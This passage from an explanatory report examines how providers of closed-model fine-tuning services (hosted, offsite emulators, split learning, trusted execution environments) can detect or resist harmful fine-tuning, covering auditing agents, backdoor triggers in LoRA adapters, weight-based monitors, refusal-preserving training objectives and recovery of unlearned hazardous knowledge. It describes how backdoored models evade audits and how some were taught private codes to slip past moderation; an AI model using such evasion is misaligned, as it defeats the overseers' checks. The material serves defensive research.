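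Screening the data does not catch every harmful job. Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, measured how much a more thorough check would catch. They tuned 13 models through OpenAI's service, eight with harmful jobs chosen to be hard to detect and five with harmless ones. An AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4 audited each model 20 times and gave it a risk score from 0 to 10.

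| What the auditor could use | Harmful jobs caught, 1% false alarms | Harmful jobs caught, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| A standard safety test of the finished model | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| The training data | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| The data, questions to the model before and after tuning, and the standard test | 35.6% | 58.8% |
| All of these, plus tests adapted to the data and other tools | 56.2% | 60.1% |

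The figures in the first column are less precise than they look. Each row includes 100 audits of harmless models, so a 1% false-alarm rate means one false alarm. When allowed no false alarms, the auditor with every tool caught only 6.2% of harmful models. A simpler version that could read the data, question the models and adapt its tests caught 45.3% under the same condition. This suggests that reading the data helps mainly because it tells the auditor what to test.

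Even a fine-tuning job that contains only harmless examples can weaken a model's refusals, as Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in tests reported in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*. *DataShield* (2026) offers a filter that measures how far the training data shift the model's activations in the direction associated with complying with requests, and flags the examples likely to weaken refusals. So even the hospital's letters might fail a safety check, and a filter like this would have to read them to identify the examples responsible.

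### Defences during training

The provider of a hosted service runs the training, so it can also change the training objective. Two methods from 2026 do this without having to find the harmful examples in the user's data.

Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Surgery*, make use of a quirk of the attention block. This block consists of many heads, each of which decides how much every token draws on other tokens. Heads often give a large share of their attention to one token, usually the first, even if it means little. Researchers call this token an attention sink. For each head h, Surgery calculates

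d_h = attention to the sink on harmful answers − attention to the sink on refusals

using the provider's own collection of harmful requests, some with harmful answers and some with refusals. Heads with a positive d_h seem to be the ones that learn harmful behaviour. The method therefore minimizes

error on the user's data + λ × the average of max(0, d_h) over all heads

Suppose a head gives the sink 60% of its attention on harmful answers and 50% on refusals. Then d_h is 0.1, and training pushes it down. If the figures were reversed, the head would add no penalty.

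SAFEHOLD, which Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing*, designed for models that write code, works on the model's answers instead. The provider chooses eight harmful requests and one standard refusal. Every training step then minimizes

error on the user's data + 0.6 × anchor + 1.0 × refusal path

The anchor measures how far the probabilities for the answer's first token have moved from those of the original model. The refusal path measures how unlikely the model finds the full text of the standard refusal. Both are necessary because a model can start to refuse and then comply anyway. After harmful fine-tuning, one model did this on 22 of the 32 requests where it had been at least 90% likely to open with a refusal. Models complied with 72% of harmful requests with the anchor alone, 43% with the refusal path alone, and 23% with both.

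The table shows the main results of the two methods.

| | Surgery | SAFEHOLD |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama 3 8B | Average of five models with 3 to 8 billion weights |
| Training examples | 1,000 | 300 |
| Share of harmful examples | 10% | 100% |
| Harmful outputs without the defence | 27.6% | 95% |
| Harmful outputs with the defence | 8.9% | 23% |
| Usefulness without the defence | 64.7% (arithmetic) | 38.2% (programming) |
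| Usefulness with the defence | 68.5% (arithmetic) | 48.4% (programming) |

Surgery kept harmful outputs below 10% even when a fifth of the examples were harmful. When none were harmful, it still reduced harmful outputs from 15.1% to 5.5%, which would matter for an honest user such as the hospital. It sometimes lowered accuracy slightly. On a news classification task, accuracy fell from 90.3% to 88.6%, while harmful outputs fell from 31.0% to 7.4%. Training with Surgery took about a quarter longer.

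These results depend on the training settings. At a tenth of the usual learning rate, Surgery reduced harmful outputs to 1.5%, but the model solved only 19.4% of the arithmetic problems, compared with 47.7% without the defence. A provider that lets users choose the learning rate would have to test the defence over the whole range.

SAFEHOLD's test was harder because all of its training examples were harmful, but this also means the experiment can't show how much the defence impairs fine-tuning for an honest user. The programming score measures general ability, not how well the model learned a legitimate task. Harmful compliance also varied widely around the average. It was 10% for Llama 3.2 3B and 39% for Mistral 7B. Halving the weight on the refusal path doubled harmful compliance for one model, from 35% to 70%.

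The SAFEHOLD baselines should be interpreted carefully too. Before any fine-tuning, the models complied with 52% of the harmful requests, partly because the grading counted any real engagement with a request as compliance. Oddly, after training without a defense, the models complied with 95% of harmful requests but reportedly refused 59% of harmless ones in a separate test.

Neither method removes the problem, so a provider would still want to test the finished model. Li and colleagues found that defences built for one stage of fine-tuning rarely stopped attacks at another, and that how well the defences worked depended on the model. This is a good reason to use several of the five points together.

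### The conflict between privacy and screening in split fine-tuning

If split fine-tuning has no privacy defence, the provider could reconstruct the user's text and run it through an ordinary filter. But the hospital's letters would then be little more private than if it had uploaded them.

If the hospital hides its text with a method like PrivPair, the filter can't read it. In the PrivPair experiments in *Privacy-Preserving Split Learning for Federated LLM Fine-Tuning*, the provider is the adversary, and every word it recovers counts as a failure. The same method also hides a malicious user's harmful job. The provider can't tell that user from the hospital, because it receives unreadable numbers from both.

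A compromise seems possible in principle, since the filter only has to detect whether a text is harmful and doesn't have to identify the patient it describes. Tian and colleagues found that a simple classifier could separate harmful from harmless requests using a model's activations. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, it scored above 0.97 in the late layers, even though harmful fine-tuning had made the models comply with at least 97% of harmful requests. The provider could run a similar classifier on the activations that pass through its layers.

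However, if the provider can reconstruct the letters from the activations, the hospital has to trust it to run only the classifier. A better design would remove the words from the activations and leave only the harmful-or-harmless signal. None of the split designs discussed here does this, and it would be hard to enforce because the user controls the layers that would remove the words.

The provider also has limited control over training. The user updates its own layers, so the provider can't make it include a penalty like Surgery's when training them. Liu and colleagues found that the early layers, which the user holds in a split design, played a larger part in learning from harmful examples and were harder to correct.

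Could the provider ignore the data and test the finished model instead? That depends mainly on who keeps the last layers:

| Arrangement | Test of the finished model | Monitoring after deployment |
|---|---|---|
| The provider keeps the last layers and the user the first | Partial, because the user's trained layers are missing | The provider produces the answers and can read them |
| The user keeps both ends | None, because the provider has only its unchanged middle layers | Only through activations |
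| The user returns both ends, as with PrivPair | Full | Full, if the provider serves the model |

The first arrangement allows the most monitoring, but it gives the provider the labels, and with them nearly all of the training text. The second gives the hospital the most privacy but leaves the provider almost nothing to test. The provider could ask the user to run test questions through its layers, but it couldn't confirm which version of the layers produced the answers.

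Returning the layers solves that problem but doesn't replace the check on the data. A provider that can test the finished model but not read the training data has roughly the same access as the auditor in the first row of the Egler table, which caught 19.4% of the harmful jobs. The provider could also ask the model its own questions, but it wouldn't know what to look for. The hospital would also give up sole control of its trained layers.

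A small trusted execution environment (TEE) on the user's side might help the provider refuse harmful jobs. The AFTune system in *Trusting What You Cannot See* uses a TEE to check that the provider trained the model as promised, whereas split fine-tuning would need a check on the user. The user's layers could run in a TEE that tests them and signs the result before the provider agrees to connect its own layers. This would again require trusting the hardware, but only for the check.

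Without something like this, the provider can control use only by choosing its customers or by ceasing to run the middle layers, without which the user's layers are useless. Ceasing to run them works only if the provider learns of a reason to stop. A provider might reasonably offer private split fine-tuning to a known hospital but not to anyone who can pay.

### A safety filter inside a TEE

A TEE avoids the dilemma by letting a program read the data when the provider can't. The checks can be part of the training program that the hospital and the provider agree on:

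1. After decrypting the letters, the program runs a classifier over them and stops the job if too many exceed an agreed limit.
2. During training, it adds a safety term such as the one in Surgery or SAFEHOLD.
3. When training ends, it puts the provider's test questions to the adapted model. The provider can upload these in encrypted form, so the hospital doesn't learn them.
4. If the model passes, the program encrypts the adapter for whoever is supposed to receive it. If the model fails, the program deletes the adapter. In both cases it reports only the verdict.

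The provider then knows that the checks ran, and the hospital knows that nothing else about its letters was disclosed. This is better than Microsoft's promise to keep only the verdict, because the hospital can verify the program.

The form of the verdict limits how much it can reveal. A pass or fail is one bit. A report on which of Microsoft's four kinds of harmful content caused the failure could carry up to four bits, and one covering OpenAI's 13 categories up to 13. Even 13 bits is far too little to hold the text of a letter, though a user who runs many jobs should count the total across all of them.

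The program has both the data and the finished model, so it could also run an auditing agent like Egler's with all its tools. The agent's own model would have to run in a TEE too. Otherwise, the letters would leave the protected area each time the agent read one.

Monitoring can continue in the same way after deployment. Rinberg (2026), in *auditor in a box tools for third party auditing*, suggests storing customers' requests in encrypted form, with a key that only the TEE holds. The provider could ask approved questions about these records, such as whether they show an attempt to develop a biological weapon, and get a limited answer. This could catch harmful projects that someone has spread over many harmless-looking requests, which a filter that sees one request at a time misses. But the hospital would have to accept that encrypted records of its requests exist.

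### Audits that already run inside TEEs

Parts of this already work. In *Attestable Audits*, Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025) built a system in which a model's owner sends encrypted weights to a TEE, and an auditor sends an encrypted test program and questions. The program runs in a sandbox, which keeps it from interfering with the rest of the TEE, and produces a single overall result. The TEE signs this result together with fingerprints of the model and the test, and publishes it in a public log. People who use the model later can check that it is the one that passed.

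Schnabl and colleagues tested a compressed version of Llama 3.1 8B on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, including one for toxic content. The model gave toxic answers to 2.4% of the prompts, close to the 2.6% for the uncompressed model on an ordinary GPU. But the TEE ran on a CPU and generated only 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 on the GPU. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens, 48 times the GPU's price. Schnabl and colleagues report 21.7 times, which matches the figure for the same CPU without a TEE. Confidential GPUs would remove most of this overhead.

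Google has since done something similar with a closed model. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced a test of a Gemini Flash Lite model with Singapore's AI Safety Institute and three other organisations. The evaluators could not see Gemini's weights, and Google could not see their questions. This is the best evidence so far that a leading provider will put a proprietary model into a TEE for others to test.

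Rinberg's system is closer to a filter for training data. An openly available language model runs in a TEE and reads private data under a plan that both parties have signed. The plan lists the inputs, every prompt and piece of code, and the permitted outputs. A public demonstration runs on real confidential hardware, but Rinberg describes it as a basic prototype not ready for regular use.

Developers can also build on open-source software such as ManaTEE, which TikTok offers for testing models inside a TEE. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* goes further and proposes letting outside evaluators measure a model's internal computations without seeing its weights. *Cove* points out that existing projects build a new protocol for every kind of audit, and aims to provide parts that developers can combine.

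None of these examples appears to screen a customer's fine-tuning job. They show that a TEE can test a hidden model and that a program can check hidden data. A provider would still have to combine both checks with training and decide what to do when the checks are wrong.

### Mistakes, updates and who writes the rules

Most of the jobs that a filter rejects may be harmless. Suppose a provider receives 100,000 jobs, of which 100 are harmful, and its auditor catches 56.2% of the harmful jobs but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It flags about 56 harmful jobs and 999 harmless ones, so about 19 out of 20 rejections are wrong. With hosted fine-tuning, staff can review the flagged jobs and approve the harmless ones. In a TEE they can't, unless the user agrees to show them the data.

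Posts on OpenAI's user forum describe such errors. In *Fine tuned model failing on safety evals*, a user reports that a model failed the safety tests although one trained earlier on the same data had passed. A reply says that OpenAI had issued an update and suggests trying again in a day or two. In *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, another user reports that the fine-tuning service rejected a file even though every example in it had passed OpenAI's public moderation tool. These few complaints don't establish how common the problem is, but they show that users can't always tell what went wrong, even in a service where people can intervene.

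The hospital would be especially at risk of this because discharge letters describe overdoses, self-harm, assaults and sexual abuse, which general filters screen for. A limit that suits an office assistant could lead the provider to reject every job from a psychiatric ward, and the hospital couldn't tell why from a verdict of "fail".

Rinberg suggests handling appeals inside the TEE. If the filter flags a job by mistake, some evidence should exist that would clear it. The user submits this evidence, or a better question for the filter to ask, and the TEE evaluates it under rules that both parties signed in advance. A public record lists every appeal with a few words about the outcome, so others can see when a user keeps trying small changes until one passes. Rinberg expects this to settle nearly all disputes, which seems optimistic. A hospital given only a one-word verdict may not know what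 evidence to offer, and the model that judges the appeal may make the same mistake as the model that flagged the job.

Updating the filter is also harder in a TEE, because both parties have to review and approve every new version. A hosted provider can change its filter overnight. One user in *Fine-tuning blocked* complains that OpenAI had blocked a dataset it had accepted a month earlier. Joint approval protects the hospital from such surprises, but it also lets an old filter stay in use after researchers have found its weaknesses. The provider could limit each approval to a few months and refuse to release its key after that.

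Letting users inspect the filter makes this problem worse. The hospital wants to do so before trusting it with patients' records, but anyone with a harmful job could then study it too. A commenter on Rinberg's post suggests using models that aren't public, but a secret model might leak information about the user's data through its verdict. To address this, the commenter proposes having five models from different companies and countries vote, and releasing only the majority's decision.

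Finally, the user and the provider have to agree on what the filter should look for. Rinberg notes that the same system can filter for biological weapons or political opinions, depending on the description it is given, so the user has good reason to insist on seeing that description. The provider won't want to negotiate a separate definition of harm with each customer. In the system by Schnabl and colleagues, an auditor and a regulator agree on the test, and the model's owner only supplies the model. A similar arrangement for fine-tuning could give all hospitals one filter that doctors had helped to write, but somebody would have to maintain it, and the provider would have to accept rules it didn't fully control.

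## Can a user misuse a released emulator or send back a harmful adapter?

A user can do both. Nobody can stop a user from retraining a released emulator for harmful purposes, so the main limit on misuse is how capable the emulator becomes. The provider has more control over a harmful adapter, because the full model with the adapter plugged in runs only on the provider's servers. But the provider never sees the training data, and testing only the finished model misses most well-hidden harmful fine-tuning jobs.

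### The emulator as a small open-weight model

The emulator and adapter together form a complete language model. The user can train it on anything, run it in private and pass copies to others, and the provider can't monitor or recall it. Xiao and colleagues argue that users can't reach "an acceptable level of performance" with it, even after fine-tuning. That argument addresses ownership rather than misuse. A paying customer would prefer the plug-in model, but someone who wants a model without refusals may accept lower quality.

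A tuned emulator can perform almost as well as the plug-in model. On the eight question-answering tests for OPT-1.3B, the untuned full model averages 42.5%, the tuned distilled emulator 46.6% and the plug-in model 49.0%. Guessing would average about 25%, since six of the tests offer four answers, one offers two and one requires a written answer. The tuned emulator's margin over guessing is therefore about 90% of the plug-in model's.

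A provider that tested the emulator only before tuning would underestimate what a user could do with it. The GradOT emulator for OPT-1.3B scores 27.3% as released, barely better than guessing, but Yao and colleagues raised its score to 45.0% by training the adapter. With LLaMA-7B, the emulator's score rose from 41.0% to 52.1%. The provider therefore has to fine-tune the emulator as hard as a determined user would, and then test it.

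OPT-1.3B is weak and public, so its emulator endangers nobody. A tuned emulator of a leading closed model would add risk if it were better at something dangerous than the open-weight models that anyone can already download and retrain. An emulator that has lost a third or more of its layers may well be weaker than those models. The main exception would be an emulator of a model with unusual specialist knowledge, for example in biology.

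### Why question-answering scores are a poor guide to danger

Part of the emulator's gain comes from learning what form a test's answers should take. WebQuestions alone accounts for 60% of the tuned OPT-1.3B emulator's lead over the untuned full model. The full model probably often gave its answers in the wrong form on that test. Without WebQuestions, the tuned LLaMA-7B emulator loses its lead, averaging 55.3% on the other seven tests against 56.9% for the untuned full model.

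Serious misuse would also often require a long series of correct steps, and emulators are much worse at these than at multiple-choice questions. Their question-answering scores may therefore overstate the danger.

The eight tests could also understate the risk of misuse. Harassment and scams need little more than fluent text, which a small model can produce. The tests don't measure fluency or whether a model refuses harmful requests. An emulator of a chat model might still refuse them at first, but a little training can change that. Egler and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which training on ten examples was enough to make a model answer harmful questions.

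### Testing the plug-in model

In offsite tuning, the provider can neither read the data nor control the training, so it loses two of the five points at which a hosted provider can refuse a job. Most published defences rely on at least one of these two points. The usual assumption, as described in *Harmful Fine-tuning Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024), is that users choose only the data and the provider runs everything else, but in offsite tuning the user also runs the training.

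The provider can still put the returned adapter into the full model and test it before anyone uses it. In experiments by Egler and colleagues, an auditing agent that could only test the models with its own questions did even worse than the standard safety test. It caught 1.4% of the harmful models at a false-alarm rate of 1%, and 6.9% at a rate of 5%. Overall, it was little better than chance at ranking harmful models above harmless ones.

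The tests miss so much because some harmful models behave well until a request has a particular form. In one example from the paper, a model gave harmful answers to 4% of the test requests, and to 57% once the auditor added a phrase found in the training data. A provider that receives only an adapter doesn't have that data, so it doesn't know which phrase to try.

Repeating the audit might help. When a second agent reviewed the results of ten separate audits, the detection rate with no false alarms rose from 5.6% to 49.4%. But those auditors could read the training data, and Egler and colleagues didn't test the same approach without that access.

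In offsite tuning, a user doesn't need to disguise the training data, so some harmful fine-tuning will be cruder than in these experiments. An adapter that makes the model comply with every harmful request would probably fail a standard test. The provider should worry more about a backdoor, which makes the model comply only when the prompt contains a trigger chosen by the user.

### Looking for backdoors in the adapter

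The provider also has the adapter's weights and can compare them with the originals. Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, look for a pattern that backdoors tend to leave. A LoRA update is a sum of rank-one pieces, each with a size σ. Linking a trigger to a fixed response is a simple change, so one piece often dominates. One of their measures is the largest piece's share of the total:

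E = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + … + σᵣ)

E is 0.8 for an update with four pieces of sizes 8, 1, 0.5 and 0.5, and 0.3 for one with sizes 3, 3, 2 and 2. The method computes five such measures for each of four attention matrices in one late layer, and a simple classifier combines the 20 numbers into a score.

For each of three models with 2 to 3 billion weights, the classifier detected all 50 backdoored adapters and wrongly flagged none of 50 harmless ones. With only 50 harmless adapters per model, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 6%. The provider would first need several hundred labelled adapters for its own model, and the test assumes the attacker doesn't know about the detector. In offsite tuning, the method might also miss a change in the early half of the adapter, because harmless and backdoored adapters were much harder to tell apart in early layers than in late ones.

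A similar test failed on a larger model. Lelle (2026), in *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, measured how unevenly an adapter's changes were spread across the model. This separated backdoored from clean adapters perfectly on a model with 1.5 billion weights. On a 7-billion-weight version, the measure ranked a backdoored adapter above a clean one only 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Random differences between training runs were larger there than the differences the backdoors made. Lelle had only four clean adapters for the larger model, so the 65% is uncertain.

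Lelle's other detector puts many different phrases in front of ordinary inputs and looks for ones that change the model's answers. It caught 83% to 87% of backdoored adapters without false alarms when none of the phrases resembled the trigger, and it worked on the larger model without new settings. One of its two measures failed completely for a trigger made of common words.

A third method monitors the model in use. *Watch the Weights* (Zhong and Raghunathan, 2025) subtracts the original weights from the tuned ones to find the directions in which each matrix changed most. A monitor then measures how closely the model's activations line up with each direction, and flags any request whose measurement falls outside the range recorded so far. It flagged 93% to 100% of answers to requests with a trigger in eight of nine setups, and 66.7% in the ninth. The false alarm rate stayed below 1%.

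This suits offsite tuning quite well because the provider has both sets of weights and only a few layers change. The method uses 40 directions per layer, or 160 for four layers. Zhong and Raghunathan prove that after n ordinary requests, the false-alarm rate with t directions is at most about 2t/n. For 160 directions, that limit is 3.2% after 10,000 requests and 0.32% after 100,000. The provider would have to collect those requests from the hospital, because discharge letters would probably look unusual compared with general chat.

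| Check | Harmful or backdoored cases caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the model (Egler and colleagues) | 1.4% | 1% |
| Standard safety test (Egler and colleagues) | 19.4% | 1% |
| Varied phrases (Lelle) | 83–87% | None among the clean adapters tested |
| Adapter weights (Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues) | 100% | None in 50 per model |
| Monitoring in use (Zhong and Raghunathan) | 93–100% in eight of nine setups | Under 1% |

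The rows are not directly comparable because the last three studies looked only for planted triggers and used much smaller models than Egler and colleagues did. A method that detects triggers may miss an adapter that weakens refusals in general. None of these studies tested adapters trained on an emulator.

### Repairing, filtering or refusing

A provider that suspects an adapter, or doesn't want to rely on detection, can try to restore the model's refusals. Among the methods Huang and colleagues survey, Safe LoRA uses the difference between a model's weights before and after safety training to find directions associated with safe behaviour, then projects the user's update onto those directions. Another method, Antidote, finds the weights most responsible for harmful answers and sets them to zero.

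*SafeGene* (2026) proposes a safety adapter that the provider trains once and can attach to models that others have tuned. For each layer, the combined change is

user's update + α × safety update

where α starts at 1, and a few examples are enough to adjust it. This would be convenient for a provider that receives many adapters.

Repair is often incomplete. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents* (2026), further training on harmless data lowered a misalignment score from 70.7 to 40.8. Lelle cites earlier work in which trigger-based behaviour survived safety training altogether. Repair can also undo some of what the user trained the model to do. An offsite provider has no examples of the user's task, so the hospital would have to check its summaries again after any repair.

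The provider can also filter requests and answers, because it serves the plug-in model. Huang and colleagues found that one moderation model missed 7.7% of harmful training examples and wrongly flagged 3.6% of harmless ones. If it had the same error rates on finished summaries, it would wrongly block about 73 of every 2,000 from the hospital. It might also miss answers in a private code, which some of the harmful fine-tuning jobs in the Egler experiments taught a model to use.

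Finally, the provider can decline to serve the model, or stop serving it later, which leaves the user with only the emulator version.

### Would a harmful change carry over to the full model?

A harmful adapter endangers the full model only if the behavior it learned on the emulator carries over. No published experiment appears to test directly whether it does. But offsite tuning is useful only because ordinary changes carry over, and the training procedure treats harmful examples like any others, so harmful changes may carry over too.

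Weakened refusals may carry over from the emulator to the full model more easily than a new skill. Learning arithmetic requires an ability that the emulator may lack, whereas the full model already has the knowledge that its refusals hold back. Indirect evidence suggests that safety-related changes can transfer between models. *Turning the Spell Around* (2025) found that a direction associated with safe behaviour in one Qwen2.5 model also made another safer, even though one had 14 billion weights and the other 32 billion. The smaller model improved more with the larger one's direction than with its own. An emulator made from the full model's own layers is more closely related to it than these two models are to each other.

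*Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compared four models from different developers after training on insecure code. A simple mathematical map could translate the direction associated with misbehaviour from any of the four to any other with better-than-chance accuracy. However, both studies moved directions that researchers had extracted from complete models, and neither moved an adapter.

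Transfer may also be weaker if a model's refusals depend mainly on layers that the emulator lacks, because training on the emulator then has little to undo, and the full model might go on refusing. Lelle traced one backdoor to the feed-forward blocks of middle and late layers, most of which the user can't change in offsite tuning. In the LoRAM experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that adapters worked less well when pruning had removed knowledge that the full model still had. Results from one size of model may not hold for another. Li and colleagues found that a backdoor reported to spread almost perfectly between languages in larger models failed completely in models with 1 to 4 billion weights.

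An experiment could settle the question with an open-weight chat model and existing safety datasets. Researchers would build several emulators of the model, then train adapters for an ordinary task, for weaker refusals and for a harmless trigger, such as one that makes the model print a fixed word. They would train each adapter twice, once on an emulator and once in the full model, and calculate

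share carried over = (plug-in model − untuned model) / (directly tuned model − untuned model)

Suppose the untuned model complies with 5% of harmful requests, the directly tuned one with 80% and the plug-in model with 65%. The plug-in model then shows 60 of the 75 percentage points gained by direct tuning, or 80%. If the gain on the ordinary task carried over equally well, the provider would have to assume that any emulator good enough for honest users is good enough for harmful ones. If the share were much lower for harmful compliance than for the ordinary task, compression would give some protection. The researchers should also run the detectors on these adapters and repeat the test with larger models.

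### Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the emulator

A provider could try to remove dangerous knowledge or behaviour from the emulator before releasing it. This would limit what the emulator can do, but the full model would still have the knowledge, and a returned adapter that weakened the model's refusals could expose it.

Removing part of a finished model gives uncertain protection against misuse. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) pruned weights linked to harmful answers and then fine-tuned the models on harmless data, which tends to weaken refusals. Harmfulness was lower than in unpruned models given the same training, by 88% for a model with 8 billion weights, 59% for one with 14 billion and 32% for one with 32 billion. A user who trained the emulator on harmful data would be a harder test.

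Knowledge that seems to have been removed from a model may also still be in it. Zhong and Raghunathan took a model that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous biology and recovered 77% of its original biology performance. They used the model's original weights, which an emulator's user wouldn't have in full.

Keeping dangerous text out of the training data from the start is probably more reliable, and Huang and colleagues cite evidence that it reduces the effect of harmful fine-tuning. But a layer-drop emulator consists of layers from the full model, which have already learned from that text. The provider would have to train a new middle section on filtered text, which would take more compute than ordinary distillation.

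How much this would harm the gradients depends on the user's task. An emulator with no information about poisons might be fine for summarizing letters about hip operations but not letters about overdoses. In the two-number example, suppose the removal lowers e* to 0.4 for the overdose letters. Training then raises a to 2.5, and the full model's error grows from 0.5 to 1.5. The adapter is the same for all letters, so training on the overdose letters could also make the other summaries worse.

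GradOT suggests a way to look for a compromise. Its score measures gradients and error on the same ordinary tasks, but a provider could measure the gradients on medical text and the error on dangerous topics:

score(δ) = ‖H_medical δ‖₁ − λ g_dangerous·δ

Changes that hurt dangerous abilities most and medical gradients least would score lowest. Nobody appears to have tried this, and it would work only to the extent that the dangerous abilities and the medical gradients depend on different weights.

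Another option is a collapse trap, which makes a model break when someone trains it on harmful data. CTRAP, one of the methods that Huang and colleagues describe, minimizes

f(w) + λ C(w − α∇h(w))

The error on safe answers is f and the error on harmful ones is h, so the expression in the second bracket is the model after one simulated step of harmful training. C is low if that model answers ordinary questions with gibberish. The trap should not affect legitimate training, but the hospital's overdose letters could trigger it if they produced gradients similar to those from harmful training. A user with the emulator could also keep training past the collapse or try other training methods, so a provider would have to test the trap against someone with full control of the weights.

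## Do these services give users what they want from open weights?

These services can give most users good results and, with the right design, keep their data private. But none of them lets a user keep a closed model once the provider or its government has decided to withdraw it, and some users want open weights mainly to avoid losing access this way.

### Why people choose open weights

Mozilla, which campaigns for open models, surveyed AI developers with the research firm SlashData in May 2026. It reports that cost and privacy were the developers' top reasons for choosing a model, while 31% of buyers prioritized licensing terms and 26% prioritized ownership. An early-2025 survey described in McKinsey's *Open source in the age of AI* found that companies were attracted to open-source AI by possible savings, a better understanding of the model and interest from their own developers.

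Public statements emphasize control more. Falconer (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are getting cheaper and better*, argues that companies want a say in where their data goes and how the model behaves, and less exposure if a vendor disappears or changes its terms. Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* adds the ability to audit and modify a model. Governments worry about depending on foreign companies, and researchers want to study how models work.

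The table shows how far each design meets these wishes when the base model is closed.

| What users want | Hosted | Offsite | Split | TEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private data | Only by promise | In training, not in use | Partly, if a defence holds | Yes, if the hardware holds |
| Deep customization | Varies by service | A few layers | Mostly the outer layers | Yes, within an agreed program |
| Lower running costs | By tuning a smaller model | No | No | No |
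| Offline use | No | The emulator only | No | On the user's premises, while the key lasts |
| Lasting access | No | The emulator only | No | No |
| Choice of supplier | No | No | No | Of cloud company, not of model |
| Inspection of internals | No | The emulator and adapter | The user's layers and the activations | Through agreed tests |
| Freedom from the provider's rules | No | The emulator only | Largely, if the text stays hidden | No |

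### Private data

Falconer notes that organisations in healthcare, law and finance often can't send data to an outside service, but can run a model on their own machines. Of the designs for closed models, a TEE comes closest to offering this. With a cloud TEE, however, the encrypted letters still leave the hospital, and the hospital's lawyers would have to decide whether its rules allow that.

Holding the weights doesn't settle every privacy question either. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that 26% of surveyed developers named security, privacy or compliance as a challenge with open models. Closed services usually come with security certification, support for US health-privacy rules and an option not to retain data. A small clinic without security staff may find such a service easier to approve than a server it has to protect itself.

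### Depth of customization

Nova Forge, a service from Amazon's cloud business AWS, gives customers access to more of the training process than most open-weight releases do. A customer can start from an early checkpoint of Amazon's Nova models, saved during or after pre-training, and mix its own data with data that Amazon has selected. Open-weight releases typically include only finished models. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none provided all the information about training data required by the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI.

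AWS argues that this access matters because a model further pre-trained only on one company's data often loses its general abilities (catastrophic forgetting). Mixing in Amazon's data is meant to prevent this. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge*, the service also supports reinforcement learning with reward functions that run in the customer's own environment. For example, a drug company could score the model's answers with its own chemistry software.

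In a testimonial on AWS's own product page, the chip maker GlobalFoundries reports that its customized Nova 2 Lite beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 20 percentage points on one coding measure and 16 on another. The comparison sets a tuned model against an untuned one, so it doesn't show how much the early checkpoints contributed. The same page includes a claim that a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open-weight model, did better than two Claude baselines at analysing energy markets. Ordinary fine-tuning of an open model may therefore be enough for a narrow task.

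Nova Forge customers apparently can't take their models elsewhere. When the service launched in December 2025, eWeek's *Here's Everything AWS Announced at re:Invent 2025* reported that Amazon didn't hand over the weights. WorkOS, a software company, wrote that the models could run only on Amazon's Bedrock service. AWS now promises that "every model you build stays yours" and that custom models stay in the customer's own AWS account, but its product page doesn't mention a way to download the weights.

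Amazon's documentation suggests that customers have limited control over the models they customize. According to AWS's *Amazon Nova customization FAQs*, the service manages the storage for files from a customization job, and customers must contact AWS support to delete them. Amazon may have changed its export rules since the launch, so a customer should get the current rules in writing before paying. The price was $100,000 a year, according to SiliconANGLE's *AWS introduces Nova Forge for training bespoke ‘Novella’ frontier models* (2025).

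The three designs in the earlier sections allow less freedom than Nova Forge, though a TEE could in principle run the same kind of training. The limits on a TEE would come from the provider, which has to approve every training program that accesses the weights.

### Cost

Many companies turn to open models because their AI bills have grown. *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026) describes how the software company SmartBear is testing which requests it could move to a cheaper open model. Fortune (2026) reports that the coding company Cursor and other US firms increasingly use Chinese open models to save money. In Mozilla's comparison of list prices on September 1, 2026, the best open model cost 60% as much as the leading closed one and 30% as much as Claude Fable 5.

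Offsite tuning, split fine-tuning and TEEs don't help users who choose open weights to save money, because they protect an expensive model and add some cost. Hosted fine-tuning can save money if a small tuned model replaces a large general one, but the user could tune a small open model instead.

A low price per token doesn't guarantee a low total bill. In Mozilla's survey, 27% of developers named the cost of infrastructure or computing as a challenge, making it the most common one. A hospital that summarizes a few dozen letters a day might pay more for a mostly idle server than for a closed model that charges by use. However, in McKinsey's survey, which covers AI tools generally, 60% of decision makers reported lower implementation costs with open source.

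### Offline use

As an example of what open models make possible, Mozilla cites farmers in East Africa who use a model on their phones to diagnose diseased cassava leaves in places with no signal. Hosted fine-tuning and offsite tuning can't support this use because the finished model runs on the provider's servers. Split fine-tuning can't either, because the model needs a connection for every word it writes.

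A user of offsite tuning keeps the emulator, which would work without a connection. The hospital could use it as a backup during a network failure, if the provider's terms allow that and the emulator's summaries are good enough.

A TEE on the user's premises can run the full model locally, but Google's version stops after 30 minutes without a connection. A provider could give users more independence by allowing a longer period, such as a month, but it would then need up to a month to stop a user who broke the rules.

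### Lasting access

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning platform in stages between May 7, 2026, and January 6, 2027, and tuned models last only as long as their base models. OpenAI's *Deprecations* lists an October 23, 2026, shutdown for tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 and several other models, and recommends newer base models as replacements. A customer who moves from a tuned GPT-4 to GPT-5.5, as recommended, loses the tuning and can't redo it there, because the platform offers fine-tuning only for versions of GPT-4.1.

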